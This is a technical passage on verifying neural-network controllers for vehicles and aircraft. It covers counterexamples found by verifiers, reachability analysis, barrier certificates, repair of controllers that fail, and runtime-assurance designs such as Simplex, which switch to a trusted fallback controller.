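The two safe results do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, which the analysis left out, or intruders that are climbing or descending. For such intruders, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well. The system also changes networks whenever the advisory changes, so a flight that begins with a safe network may be using an unsafe one a second later. The proof covers the whole loop only if every network it can switch to passes. The "do not climb" result also depended on Mosaic's exact final check, because the straight-line approximation alone produced false counterexamples.

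### Networks that test well and fail the query

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew the airship for 30,000 time steps without a crash, and they expected it to be safe or nearly so. Verification took 4.1 hours and found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The solver confirmed a concrete counterexample in 72 regions.

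The simulator had drawn each gust at random from a uniform distribution, and the airship got into trouble only after particular sequences of gusts. If a crash requires ten gusts in a row from the worst tenth of the range, random sampling will produce that sequence on average once in ten billion tries, whereas the proof has to cover every permitted sequence. An operator who trusted the simulator's wind model could reasonably accept those odds, but in real weather one strong gust often follows another, so the dangerous sequences may be much more common.

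Prebet and colleagues found a similar contrast with networks trained to follow another car on a simulated highway. The car ahead rarely braked hard in the simulator's usual traffic, and when the researchers made it do so, their first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. They trained a second, smaller network with frequent emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. The verification program still returned 11,059 counterexample regions for it. Simulations that started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked hard.

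The simulator caused a few of these crashes. In 181 runs in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking car ahead, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the safety proof rules out. The simulator's time steps were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. Almost all of the crashes the network had caused remained.

The simulator also differed from the written specification behind the plant model. In its default settings, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. A proof that assumes braking slows the car doesn't apply to a network trained with those settings, so Prebet and colleagues retrained theirs with direct braking. They could defend changing the simulator's settings rather than the model because the specification was explicit.

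### Size, images and trust in the tools

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified have 270 ReLU units. Reports of verifying much larger networks usually concern a narrower question. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the task was only to check whether small changes to the pixels of a given image could change the classification. A controller needs a guarantee for every state in which it may operate, and the number of pieces to check can grow exponentially with the number of units. The method therefore suits small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as those that replace large tables.

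Camera images have too many inputs for this method. One set of competition problems avoids this by adding a second network that generates the image. The combined network for a taxiing aircraft has four inputs: the distance from the centreline, the heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verification program can cover all values of these inputs, but the result applies only to images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

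Nonlinear conditions are becoming easier to handle. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries, came out in 2026 and allows them. The 2026 competition included 50 nonlinear cruise-control problems in the new format, and alpha-beta-CROWN scored highest on them. *NNV3* (2026) describes a tool that can also check a network whose weights may vary slightly, which could help when engineers store weights with fewer digits. Where an exact analysis would take too long, the tool gives a probabilistic answer, which isn't enough for the VerSAILLE theorem.

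The theorem also relies on the verification program being correct. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but "no counterexample exists" is much harder to check. Of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, eight gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN did so once and nnenum did so 58 times. Mosaic uses an earlier version of nnenum for its network analysis. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such errors. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to supply a proof with every "no counterexample" answer, so that a separate program can check it. Rounding is also a concern, because many tools reason about exact numbers while the network runs on a processor that rounds.

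A similar problem can arise with the envelope. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, note that fast numerical programs can compute envelopes for complicated plants, but that these programs round their numbers and nobody has formally verified them. They therefore let the fast program do the search and return a compact piece of evidence for each difficult step, which KeYmaera X then checks. A mistake in the search makes the check fail, which leaves the engineer still without an envelope but prevents a wrong one from being accepted as proved.

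## Invariants, history constraints and progress over time

An invariant must hold at the start, exclude every collision and still hold after any round of the loop. The condition p > 0 fails the last requirement. A car that is 9 m from the lorry and travelling at 10 m/s satisfies it, but will crash whatever the command, because it needs 10 m to stop. The stronger condition p > v²/(2B) meets all three requirements, provided that every command lies in the envelope.

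Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, call the states from which a violation is unavoidable the losing set. The mistake that causes a crash can therefore come well before the crash. Suppose a network lets the car coast at 10 m/s when it is 14 m from the lorry. Half a second later the gap is 9 m, and although the network now brakes fully, the car hits the lorry about 1.4 seconds later at 3.2 m/s. The mistake was coasting, since the three braking commands that followed were the best available.

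VerSAILLE avoids the search for an invariant by reusing the one in the old proof. If nobody has proved an envelope, engineers have to establish an invariant for the loop containing the network. They can compute all the states the loop can reach, or look for a function whose sign separates those states from the unsafe ones.

### Following every state forward

Reachability analysis starts with a box of possible starting states. A verification program bounds the network's commands over the whole box, and the plant model then gives a new box that contains every possible next state. As Li and colleagues explain, repeating this step produces a tube that contains all trajectories starting in the first box. If no part of the tube touches an unsafe state, the loop is safe for the number of steps computed.

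The boxes usually contain states that the loop can't reach, and the excess can grow from round to round. Suppose a plant turns its state by 45° in each round, as an oscillating system might. An upright box that encloses a turned square must be about 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight rounds the true set of states is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as it was at the start, an excess that engineers call wrapping error.

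A program can reduce the error by keeping a formula that links each later state to the starting state, but this takes more computation. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combine the two approaches in a tool called CLIPPER, described in *Closing the Loop*. It computes plain boxes first, uses the linked formulas where the boxes are too coarse, and splits the states at any step if the result is still inconclusive. They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for verifying neural control systems. Eight of the specifications hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them. The table compares it with CORA, the strongest of the five other tools tested.

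| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | Inconclusive |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

CLIPPER is slower on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns, and CLIPPER reports axis-aligned boxes. None of the six tools solved the quadrotor or docking problem. Docking has only four state variables, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is. The proofs also concern simplified plants whose state variables change at a constant rate during each step. With a half-second step, a simplified car that starts at 10 m/s and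 accelerates at 2 m/s² would cover 5 m instead of 5.25 m.

Reachability analysis can handle many variables over a short time. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) bounded the motion of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in about 0.2 seconds of computation. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those of 100,000 sampled flights. But for a single quadrotor with a neural controller, over horizons up to five times longer than in their main tests, the computed sets became infinitely large in 42% of cases. Splitting the ranges of the three attitude angles reduced this to 24%.

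*Vancomycert* describes closed-loop verifiers as fundamentally limited to finite horizons because their errors compound, but a verifier can give a guarantee with no time limit if the set of states it computes for one round lies entirely inside the set for the round before. Every later set will then lie inside it too, so the program can stop, and the states computed so far form an invariant. For example, once every car in the set has stopped short of the lorry and the network keeps the brakes on, further rounds add no new states. This happens only if feedback draws the states together faster than the approximation spreads them apart.

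### Barrier certificates

The other method replaces the long calculation with a single function h, called a barrier certificate, that assigns a number to each state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state
- h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state
- ḣ(x) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 in every state where h(x) ≥ 0

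Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the closed-loop system runs, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The third condition lets h fall while it is positive but not when it has reached zero. A trip that starts with h at zero or above therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

For the car, a natural choice is h = p − v²/(2B), the distance left over after an emergency stop. Under full braking, h stays constant. When the car coasts at 10 m/s, h falls by 10 m per second. With α(h) = 2h, the third condition requires h to be at least 5 m, which means a gap of 15 m, the same as the envelope requires. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², h falls by 14 m per second, so the condition requires a gap of 17 m, while the envelope requires 17.35 m.

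From a gap of 17.2 m, the accelerating car needs 12.1 m to stop after half a second but has only 11.95 m left. The third condition has to hold at every moment, but this car can't change its command until the next round. For such a controller, engineers use a discrete-time version, in which h must still be zero or more after a whole round. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a discrete-time version that can also take several consecutive steps into account. It cites the standard result that such a certificate exists whenever the system is safe, so the difficulty is finding one.

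Engineers often train a second neural network to serve as h. They run a verification program that looks for a state that breaks one of the conditions, add any such state to the training data, and repeat until the check succeeds or time runs out. The check is the slow part because the third condition involves the network's slope as well as its value. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) encloses the value and slope between linear functions on small regions and splits the regions where the result is inconclusive. This method verified larger networks than solvers that work with the exact formulas could handle.

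Their method checks a control barrier function, whose third condition needs to hold for only at least one available command. This proves that a safe command exists, but not that the learned controller issues it. The engineer still has to substitute the network's own command into the condition, or treat the set of commands that satisfy it as an envelope and check that the network's command stays inside.

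Checking a certificate everywhere takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a single trip passes through almost none of these points, so they propose checking the certificate during operation, only in the region the system could reach in the next few moments. If a vehicle needs two seconds to stop and the program observes it every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. This gives a warning in time to stop, but doesn't prove before the trip begins that the certificate will hold throughout.

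Alavi and colleagues avoid the large grid for monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers a later state. Road traffic is often monotone, since adding cars to one road now doesn't lead to fewer cars later. If higher values are also never safer, a program can check the boundaries of a limited number of cells instead of filling them with test points. Under mild assumptions about the cells, the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of variables. The team certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 states and a traffic network with 1,000.

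The car's plant is monotone if position increases towards the lorry, because a higher position, speed or acceleration never lowers a later position or speed. But a network that brakes harder as the gap shrinks breaks this pattern, since a car that starts nearer the lorry may end up slower. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can form part of a larger monotone one, although the larger system may include behaviour that the real one never shows. A record of 13,659 states therefore doesn't show that verification now works for every learned controller of that size.

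### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, an engineer can retrain the network, but this may introduce new faults elsewhere. Correcting only the last command before the crash may come too late. The ReachECO method of Kresse and colleagues changes selected commands and proves the result safe. It requires a controller that divides the state space into finitely many boxes, or cells, and issues one fixed command in each. Such a controller can still learn by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. The repair works as follows:

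1. A program follows the possible states forward until some of them could enter an unsafe or losing state.
2. From the box of states just before the failure, it searches for other commands that keep the system safe.
3. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches for a safe sequence that is one step longer.
4. A solver chooses one command for each cell so that all the repairs found so far work together, with few changes to the original controller.
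5. The program resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The fourth step is necessary because two repairs may require different commands in the same cell. If the solver finds no compatible choice, the search goes further back. Any repaired controller the method returns is safe in the plant model, but the original controller may still be safe if the method returns "unknown".

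Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise-control controllers for gaps of up to 100 on the model's scale. They gave the program only the definition of a collision and allowed full braking as the alternative command. Verification and repair took 19 seconds on average and changed commands in about 13% of the cells. All five runs ended in a set that no longer grew, so the guarantees have no time limit. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. In a smaller version of the problem with more alternative commands, storing the states already proved lost cut the average time from 163 to 29 seconds.

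On a docking problem with a larger starting region than the competition's, ReachECO certified three controllers all the way to docking, more than 850 steps. The runs took 15 to 65 minutes. Before its repair, one controller had failed in about 24% of simulated attempts from that region. The repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. None of the six tools in the CLIPPER comparison could settle docking over 40 steps for the competition's own neural network. Much of ReachECO's advantage probably comes from the type of controller, because a program doesn't have to approximate a command that is constant across a cell.

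In a third test, a simulated car completed 1,000 runs without a failure, but the analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. The simulated car had almost never visited some of those cells. The analysis may have found rare failures that the simulations missed, or the failures may have existed only in its approximation. All three problems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main remaining challenge.

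### When the plant differs from its model

All these proofs are about the plant model. Engineers can make them apply to a range of plants by adding a disturbance, an unknown quantity that may take any value within a stated limit at each moment. Suppose the car's real acceleration can differ from the command by up to 1 m/s² in either direction. Full braking then guarantees a deceleration of only 4 m/s². A car told to coast at 10 m/s may reach 10.5 m/s, cover 5.125 m in half a second and then need another 13.78 m to stop. Coasting now requires a gap of 18.9 m instead of 15 m.

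The proof covers every car whose error stays within the limit, including one whose brakes are weaker on some days than on others. The method of Lin and colleagues allows for such disturbances and for perception errors, and CLIPPER allows for a disturbance at each step. A wider limit makes every computed set larger, making it harder to reach a set that stops growing or to find a certificate.

If the true error exceeds the limit even once, the theorem no longer applies to the trip. Engineers can test the assumption by comparing predicted and measured states on recorded drives. A single step outside the limit shows that the assumption is false, but finding none in a thousand steps doesn't prove that the next step will stay within the limit.

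The problem is more serious when the plant model is itself a neural network trained on measurements. Shen and Chou state that their planning guarantees hold for the learned model, and suggest adding calibrated error bounds from conformal methods. Those bounds allow a small chance of error, so the guarantee for the real robot would be probabilistic. Alavi and colleagues use a simulator and the knowledge that the system is monotone instead of a written model, so their certificates are proofs about the simulator.

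### Limits on how commands may change

Some history constraints concern the commands. A manufacturer might promise that the acceleration command never changes by more than 2.5 m/s² from one round to the next. The two-unit network from the previous section violates this constraint, although its command varies smoothly with the gap. At 10 m/s and a gap of 18 m, it commands coasting. One round, or half a second, later, the gap is 13 m and it commands full braking, a change of 5 m/s².

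To find this fault, a program has to examine two consecutive rounds and the plant's response between them. If the network receives its previous command as an input, one round is enough, because the constraint becomes an ordinary postcondition that compares the new command with that input. Liskov and Wing's constraint relates any two states, not just consecutive ones. Adding up the single-round limits gives a permitted difference of 2.5k m/s² for states k rounds apart.

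Such a limit also changes the invariant. A car that has been coasting at 10 m/s can brake at only 2.5 m/s² for the next half second, and fully after that. It covers 4.69 m in the first half second, slows to 8.75 m/s and then needs another 7.66 m, so it stops in 12.34 m instead of 10 m. At a gap of 11 m, a car that is already braking fully can stop in time, but one that has been coasting at the same speed cannot. The old invariant p > v²/(2B) is therefore too weak, and the state must include the previous command.

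A limit on reversing alerts works similarly. Suppose a collision-avoidance system may not change from "climb" to "descend" within ten seconds. The vertical version of ACAS X uses a separate network for each previous advisory, so an engineer could use a verification program to check whether the "climb" network ever advises a descent. But that check would miss a sequence that goes from "climb" to "clear of conflict" and then to "descend". To exclude it, the engineer has to add a timer that counts the seconds since the last climb advisory. The engineer must also repeat the safety proof, because a late reversal may be the only way to avoid a collision if the other aircraft changes course.

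### Networks with memory

A recurrent neural network carries numbers, called its hidden state, from one round to the next. Its command depends on the hidden state and the current gap and speed, so it may brake in one round and coast in another at the same gap and speed. The state of the closed loop therefore includes the hidden state, and the postcondition must hold for every hidden state that can occur.

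Those values can be hard to determine. Suppose a network has one memory unit that keeps 90% of its old value in each round and adds an input between 0 and 1. If the unit starts at zero, its value never exceeds 10, and an engineer can use that bound as an invariant. If the unit instead keeps 100% of its old value, it can reach 100 after 100 rounds and 1,000 after 1,000. Tests on short drives then miss memory values that occur only on long ones, even if the tests cover every gap and speed.

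One way to analyse such a network is to unroll it by making a copy for each round and connecting the copies into one large network without memory. At two commands per second, a ten-minute drive needs 1,200 copies. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes the exact set of reachable states without unrolling, using a representation that records which ReLU units are active. The method can also work backwards from a set of target states, such as collisions, to all the states that lead there.

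The exact representation still grows, because each unit that could be either active or inactive adds a yes-or-no variable. Zhang and Xu therefore let the engineer limit how many of these variables are used. The program represents the units that most affect the approximation exactly and encloses the others in triangles. A lower limit reduces computation but produces a larger set, which may be too large to show that the loop is safe. Their method also assumes that a recurrent network approximates the plant and that all hidden states start at zero. One of their examples follows a network with ten hidden units for five steps.

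### When the network changes

If a network keeps learning during operation, each update produces a new controller that the old proof does not cover. For statistical reasons, test drives with the earlier weights do not show that the new controller is safe either. Checks of the vertical aircraft networks took between 17 minutes and more than five hours, so a network that learned from each minute of driving would be hundreds of versions ahead before the slowest check finished. It is safer to let a copy learn in the background and install it only after it has been verified.

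Engineers should compare each new version with the original contract, not just with the previous version. If every update may change a command by 0.3 m/s², ten acceptable updates can change it by 3 m/s².

How much of the old proof still holds after an update depends on the method. With a control envelope, the argument about the plant stays valid, and engineers have to repeat only the check of the network's commands. With a barrier certificate, the network's command appears only in the third condition, so the other two still hold. If the third condition now fails, the new network may still be safe, but engineers need a different certificate to prove it. With reachability analysis, they have to start again from the first step at which the new commands could differ from the old ones.

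The check of the network itself can often reuse earlier work. Suppose an update raises the first weight of 2.5 in the two-unit network to 2.6:

N(p) = −5 + 2.6 · ReLU(p − 15) − 2.5 · ReLU(p − 17)

The proof that the old network never accelerates at gaps between 10 and 20 m split that range at 17 m. A program that starts with the same split immediately finds that the new network's command can reach 0.2 m/s² in the lower part and 0.5 m/s² in the upper part, so the old conclusion is false for the new network. But at 10 m/s, accelerating at 0.5 m/s² is safe above a gap of 15.57 m, so the new commands are still within the envelope. Reusing the split saved some searching, but the bounds had to be computed again.

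*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes several tools of this kind. IVAN reuses the case splits that succeeded for a related network, and FANC transfers bounds between approximate versions of a network. The paper's own method, for a fixed network whose contract changes, records combinations of active and inactive units that led to a contradiction and reuses them when the conditions for reuse hold. A combination that is impossible over a range of speeds is also impossible over any part of that range, so the method would help an engineer who narrows the range but not one who widens it or retrains the network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) cites a method by Wei and Liu for verifying a network online as its weights change.

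Equivalence checking can be enough if the old network's commands stayed far enough within the envelope. Suppose its commands in some region were always at least 0.5 m/s² below the highest permitted value. If an update changes no command there by more than 0.3 m/s², the envelope still permits the new commands.

### Deadlines and reaching the goal

Liskov and Wing's 1994 definition of behavioural subtyping doesn't require a replacement to ever reach its goal, and ordinary preconditions and postconditions don't limit how long a method may take.

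Engineers can include deadlines in a safety proof by adding a clock to the state. The requirement "the car arrives within 60 seconds" fails as soon as the clock passes 60 and the car hasn't arrived. The competition problems that Akinwande and colleagues used include requirements of this kind, which a program checks by testing whether all the reachable states lie in the goal region at some step before the limit. No trip of finite length can disprove "the car arrives eventually", because a car that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive later.

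To prove that a system will eventually reach its goal, engineers use a function that measures how much remains to be done. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes two traditional kinds. A ranking function shows that a computer program ends, because its value falls at every step towards a minimum that it reaches when the program stops. A Lyapunov function is used similarly for physical systems, and its value falls along every path until the system settles at its resting point.

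The size of each decrease matters. If a car's distance to its destination decreases by at least 0.5 m in every round, a car that starts 100 m away arrives within 200 rounds, or 100 seconds. If each round halves the remaining distance, the car makes progress in every round but never arrives.

### Giving the learned controller a time limit

Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, keep the promise of arrival without proving anything about the network's progress. They use a behaviour tree, a structure from computer games that repeatedly tests conditions in a fixed order and runs the matching action. In their design, the tree makes these choices at every step:

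1. If the system is too close to danger, an emergency controller acts.
2. Otherwise, if the learned controller's time has run out, the old model-based controller acts.
3. Otherwise, the learned controller acts.

Without the time limit, a learned controller could forever steer a robot towards a cliff while the emergency controller kept bringing it back. The robot would be safe but would never reach its goal. With the limit, the old controller eventually takes over for good, except during emergencies.

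The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The emergency controller keeps the system out of the unsafe region and brings it back to a safe distance within a bounded time.
- The zone in which it acts is so wide that the other controllers cannot cross it in a single step.
- The old controller reaches the goal within a bounded time from every state in a known region, called its region of attraction.
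- The old and learned controllers have the same goal.

The emergency controller must also hand over in a state from which the old controller can reach the goal, and must not intervene again after that. In the simplest version of the theorem, the area in which the emergency controller stays inactive must exactly match the old controller's region of attraction together with the goal. Sprague and Ögren acknowledge that this is hard to achieve and to check. Their second theorem uses two areas instead. The emergency controller acts when the system leaves the larger area and stops only when it has brought the system into the smaller one. The smaller area must lie inside the old controller's region of attraction or the goal, and the larger one must contain both. If the old controller starts in the larger area but outside its region of attraction, it must take the system out of the larger area within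 a finite time. Otherwise the system could stay there indefinitely without reaching the goal or triggering the emergency controller.

The theorems assume little about the network beyond the common goal and a limit on how far it can move the system in one step. As a result, the worst-case arrival is later. If the emergency controller needs at most 5 seconds, the old controller needs at most 20 seconds and the network is limited to 10 seconds, the bound is 35 seconds. A manufacturer with a deadline of 30 seconds would have to cut the network's limit to 5 seconds.

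Sprague and Ögren tried the design on a simulated cart that swings a hanging pole upright. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 50 units on 354,918 examples from optimal manoeuvres. They measured effort by impulse, the total force applied over time.

| Controller | Time to finish | Impulse |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal manoeuvre | 10.249 s | 3.696 N·s |
| Neural network | 10.253 s | 3.734 N·s |
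| Model-based controller | 20.161 s | 8.402 N·s |
| Behaviour tree | 14.785 s | 4.479 N·s |

The tree uses about 20% more effort than the network alone, but a little over half as much as the model-based controller. In one simulation, the network reached its 10-second time limit slightly before it could finish the manoeuvre, so the choice of limit can affect performance considerably. The network-alone result also relied on the old controller, which took over near the upright position because the network was inaccurate there.

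In this design the old controller remains part of the machine, and its replacement is the whole tree rather than the network alone. The manufacturer does not need a proof about the network but still has to prove that the emergency and model-based controllers do what the theorem assumes.

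## Runtime assurance: switching between the learned and the verified controller

Sprague and Ögren could guarantee arrival without proving anything about the network's progress, because another controller took over when the network's time ran out. Engineers can protect safety in a similar way by leaving the network unverified and placing a monitor between it and the plant. In each control cycle, the network outputs a command, and the monitor either passes it on or switches to a trusted fallback controller. The old contract then applies to the network, monitor and fallback together, which can satisfy the postcondition rule even if the network alone would fail it.

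Control engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the added part as a function that takes the current state and the proposed command and returns a safe command as close as possible to the proposal. The safety argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so a manufacturer can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof. Engineers still have to prove that the fallback and the monitor work correctly, and the proof still depends on the plant model. Hobbs and colleagues also expect some confidence in the primary controller, since they see runtime assurance as adding to that confidence, not replacing it.

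### Upgrading a controller in a running plant

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s to install new control software while a plant kept running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated it on a machine for plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. A new program might run such a process better but contain an undiscovered fault. With Simplex, the factory could try the new program with a trusted controller ready to take over.

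In 2001 Lui Sha, one of the architecture's inventors, argued more generally that reliability depends mainly on having a simple core that can perform the critical functions. Engineers often guard against software faults by having several teams write different versions of the same program, but each team then gets only part of the budget. According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, splitting the budget this way can make a system more or less reliable, depending on the architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

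The argument is even stronger for neural networks. Three networks trained on the same images will probably misread the same unusual lorry, so a vote among them helps little. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about design faults that redundant components share, and recommends combining different algorithms or sensors instead.

### The switching rule

The fallback can help only if it takes over in time. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set R as a set of safe states that the system does not leave while the fallback is in control. If the car's fallback always brakes at the full 5 m/s², R contains every state in which the gap exceeds the stopping distance, p > v²/(2B). This condition is the invariant from the old proof.

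The monitor admits a command only if every state the command can lead to, up to and including the next check, lies in R. Otherwise, the fallback acts until the next check.

The rule has to cover the whole interval, not just its end. Suppose a drone flying at 10 m/s is 2 m from a thin wire. Half a second later it would be 3 m beyond the wire, where it could stop safely. A monitor that tested only that final state would therefore let it fly into the wire.

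Safety follows by induction:

1. The trip starts in R.
2. Suppose the system is in R at some check. If the monitor admits the network's command, the rule keeps the system in R until the next check. If the monitor refuses it, the fallback acts, and by the definition of R the system again stays in R.
3. The system is therefore in R at the next check too, and so on for the rest of the trip. Since R contains no unsafe state, the system is always safe.

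The proof assumes nothing about the proposals. They could come from a network, a tired driver or a random number generator.

Suppose the car approaches the parked lorry at 10 m/s with a gap of 16 m, and the monitor checks a new command every half second. The monitor refuses a command to accelerate at 2 m/s², because the car would need 17.35 m to stop. It admits a command to coast, which needs 15 m. After half a second of coasting, the gap is 11 m and the speed is still 10 m/s, so the monitor admits only braking harder than about 3.9 m/s². If the network proposes braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 10.9 m and the network keeps control. If it proposes 3 m/s², the car needs 11.85 m, so the fallback brakes fully and stops the car 1 m from the lorry.

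For this car, the monitor accepts exactly the commands that the control envelope permits. Teuber and colleagues use a verification program to check an envelope for every state before the trip begins. The monitor evaluates the same kind of formula for one state and one command at a time, which takes a few multiplications.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to carry out the test, and the choice affects how often the fallback intervenes. First, a monitor can ignore the proposed command and hand over whenever some command could take the plant out of R before the next check. At 10 m/s this monitor would hand over at any gap up to 17.35 m, so it would interrupt the network at 16 m even if the network proposed braking. Second, a monitor can simulate the proposed command for one step, as in the calculation above. Third, if disturbances affect the plant, one simulation isn't enough, and the monitor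 has to compute a set containing every possible next state. For a car whose acceleration can be off by 1 m/s², coasting requires a gap of 18.9 m, so the monitor would reject it at 16 m.

### Proof in advance or calculation on board

Later designs differ mainly in how much engineers establish before operation and how much the machine computes as it runs.

| Design | Established in advance | Computed in operation | Response to an unsafe proposal |
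|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Simplex | A safe fallback and its recoverable set | Whether the next state lies in the set | The fallback takes over |
| Real-time reachability | A safe fallback, or a small region where it is safe | The states the plant could soon reach | The fallback takes over |
| Black-Box Simplex | A plant model, a correct checker and one safe starting plan | Whether the fallback's latest plan is safe | The last approved plan continues |
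| Shield | A finite model and the safe actions in each of its states | The current entry in a table | A safe action replaces the proposal |
| Control-barrier filter | A barrier function | The nearest command that satisfies its condition | The filter adjusts the proposal |
| Component-based Simplex | A contract for each component and a proof that the contracts make the system safe | Whether each component will keep its contract | One or more components switch |

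A classical monitor is fast because the difficult calculation, finding a large recoverable set, is done in advance. For linear plants with linear limits, engineers can use a standard method to calculate a fallback and its recoverable set together, but no such direct method exists for nonlinear plants. A common approximation is an ellipsoid, which leaves out recoverable states near the corners of the true set, so the monitor intervenes when it doesn't need to.

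A fixed safe set also has to be smaller if it must cover changing conditions. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s stops in 10 m on a dry road and 12.5 m on a wet one, so a single set for both must assume 12.5 m even in dry weather. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses many pieces of the state and parameter space in advance and assembles the set that fits the current conditions during operation. It also lets the monitor choose among several fallback controllers. On a path-following robot, each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

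A monitor can also work without a formula for the recoverable set. It simulates the proposed command for one step, then simulates the fallback from there, and admits the command if the simulated run stays safe and ends in a small region already known to be safe. For the car, that region is standstill. With 16 m to go, the monitor would simulate half a second of coasting and two seconds of full braking, after which the car stops with 1 m to spare. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling as the corresponding safe state for fixed-wing aircraft, and certain orbits for spacecraft. Such a monitor is easy to update because an engineer only has to change the model it simulates. But long simulations are more sensitive to noise, and if disturbances matter, the monitor must compute sets of states, which may take longer than the control period allows.

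### Black-Box Simplex: checking the fallback's plan

A fallback that must avoid several moving objects can be as hard to verify as the learned controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the requirement to verify it in advance. Their design repeats these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
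2. The fallback writes a plan that begins with this command and continues with commands meant to bring the system to safety.
3. The monitor checks the plan by simulation, or by reachability analysis if there are disturbances.
4. If the plan is safe for all later time, the monitor stores it in place of the previous one. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the previous plan.
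5. The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

In the car example, at 16 m the monitor would store the plan "coast for half a second, then brake fully". At 11 m, the network proposes braking at 3 m/s². The new plan ends in a collision, so the monitor rejects it and continues with the stored plan, whose next command is full braking.

The proof is again by induction. The stored plan is always safe from the current state, because the remainder of a safe plan is safe and only another safe plan can replace it. Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the learned controller never loses control if all its commands leave the system recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. This second theorem matters because a monitor that rejected every plan would also be safe.

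Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated robots that start on a circle and have to cross to the opposite side. In a run with seven robots, the fallback itself produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan took all the robots to safety. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals and every robot arrived. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed of 1.7. When they added sensor error or disturbances for seven robots, computing the reachable sets took about 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

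Their other study used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle at 807 ft/s. The main controller flew each aircraft straight across the circle. This time the neural networks were in the fallback controller, which used ACAS Xu networks designed mostly for two aircraft. The monitor required 1,500 ft of separation. The table gives the smallest distance between any two aircraft.

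| Aircraft | Networks without the monitor | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much wider detours. With 15, the aircraft fell into a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

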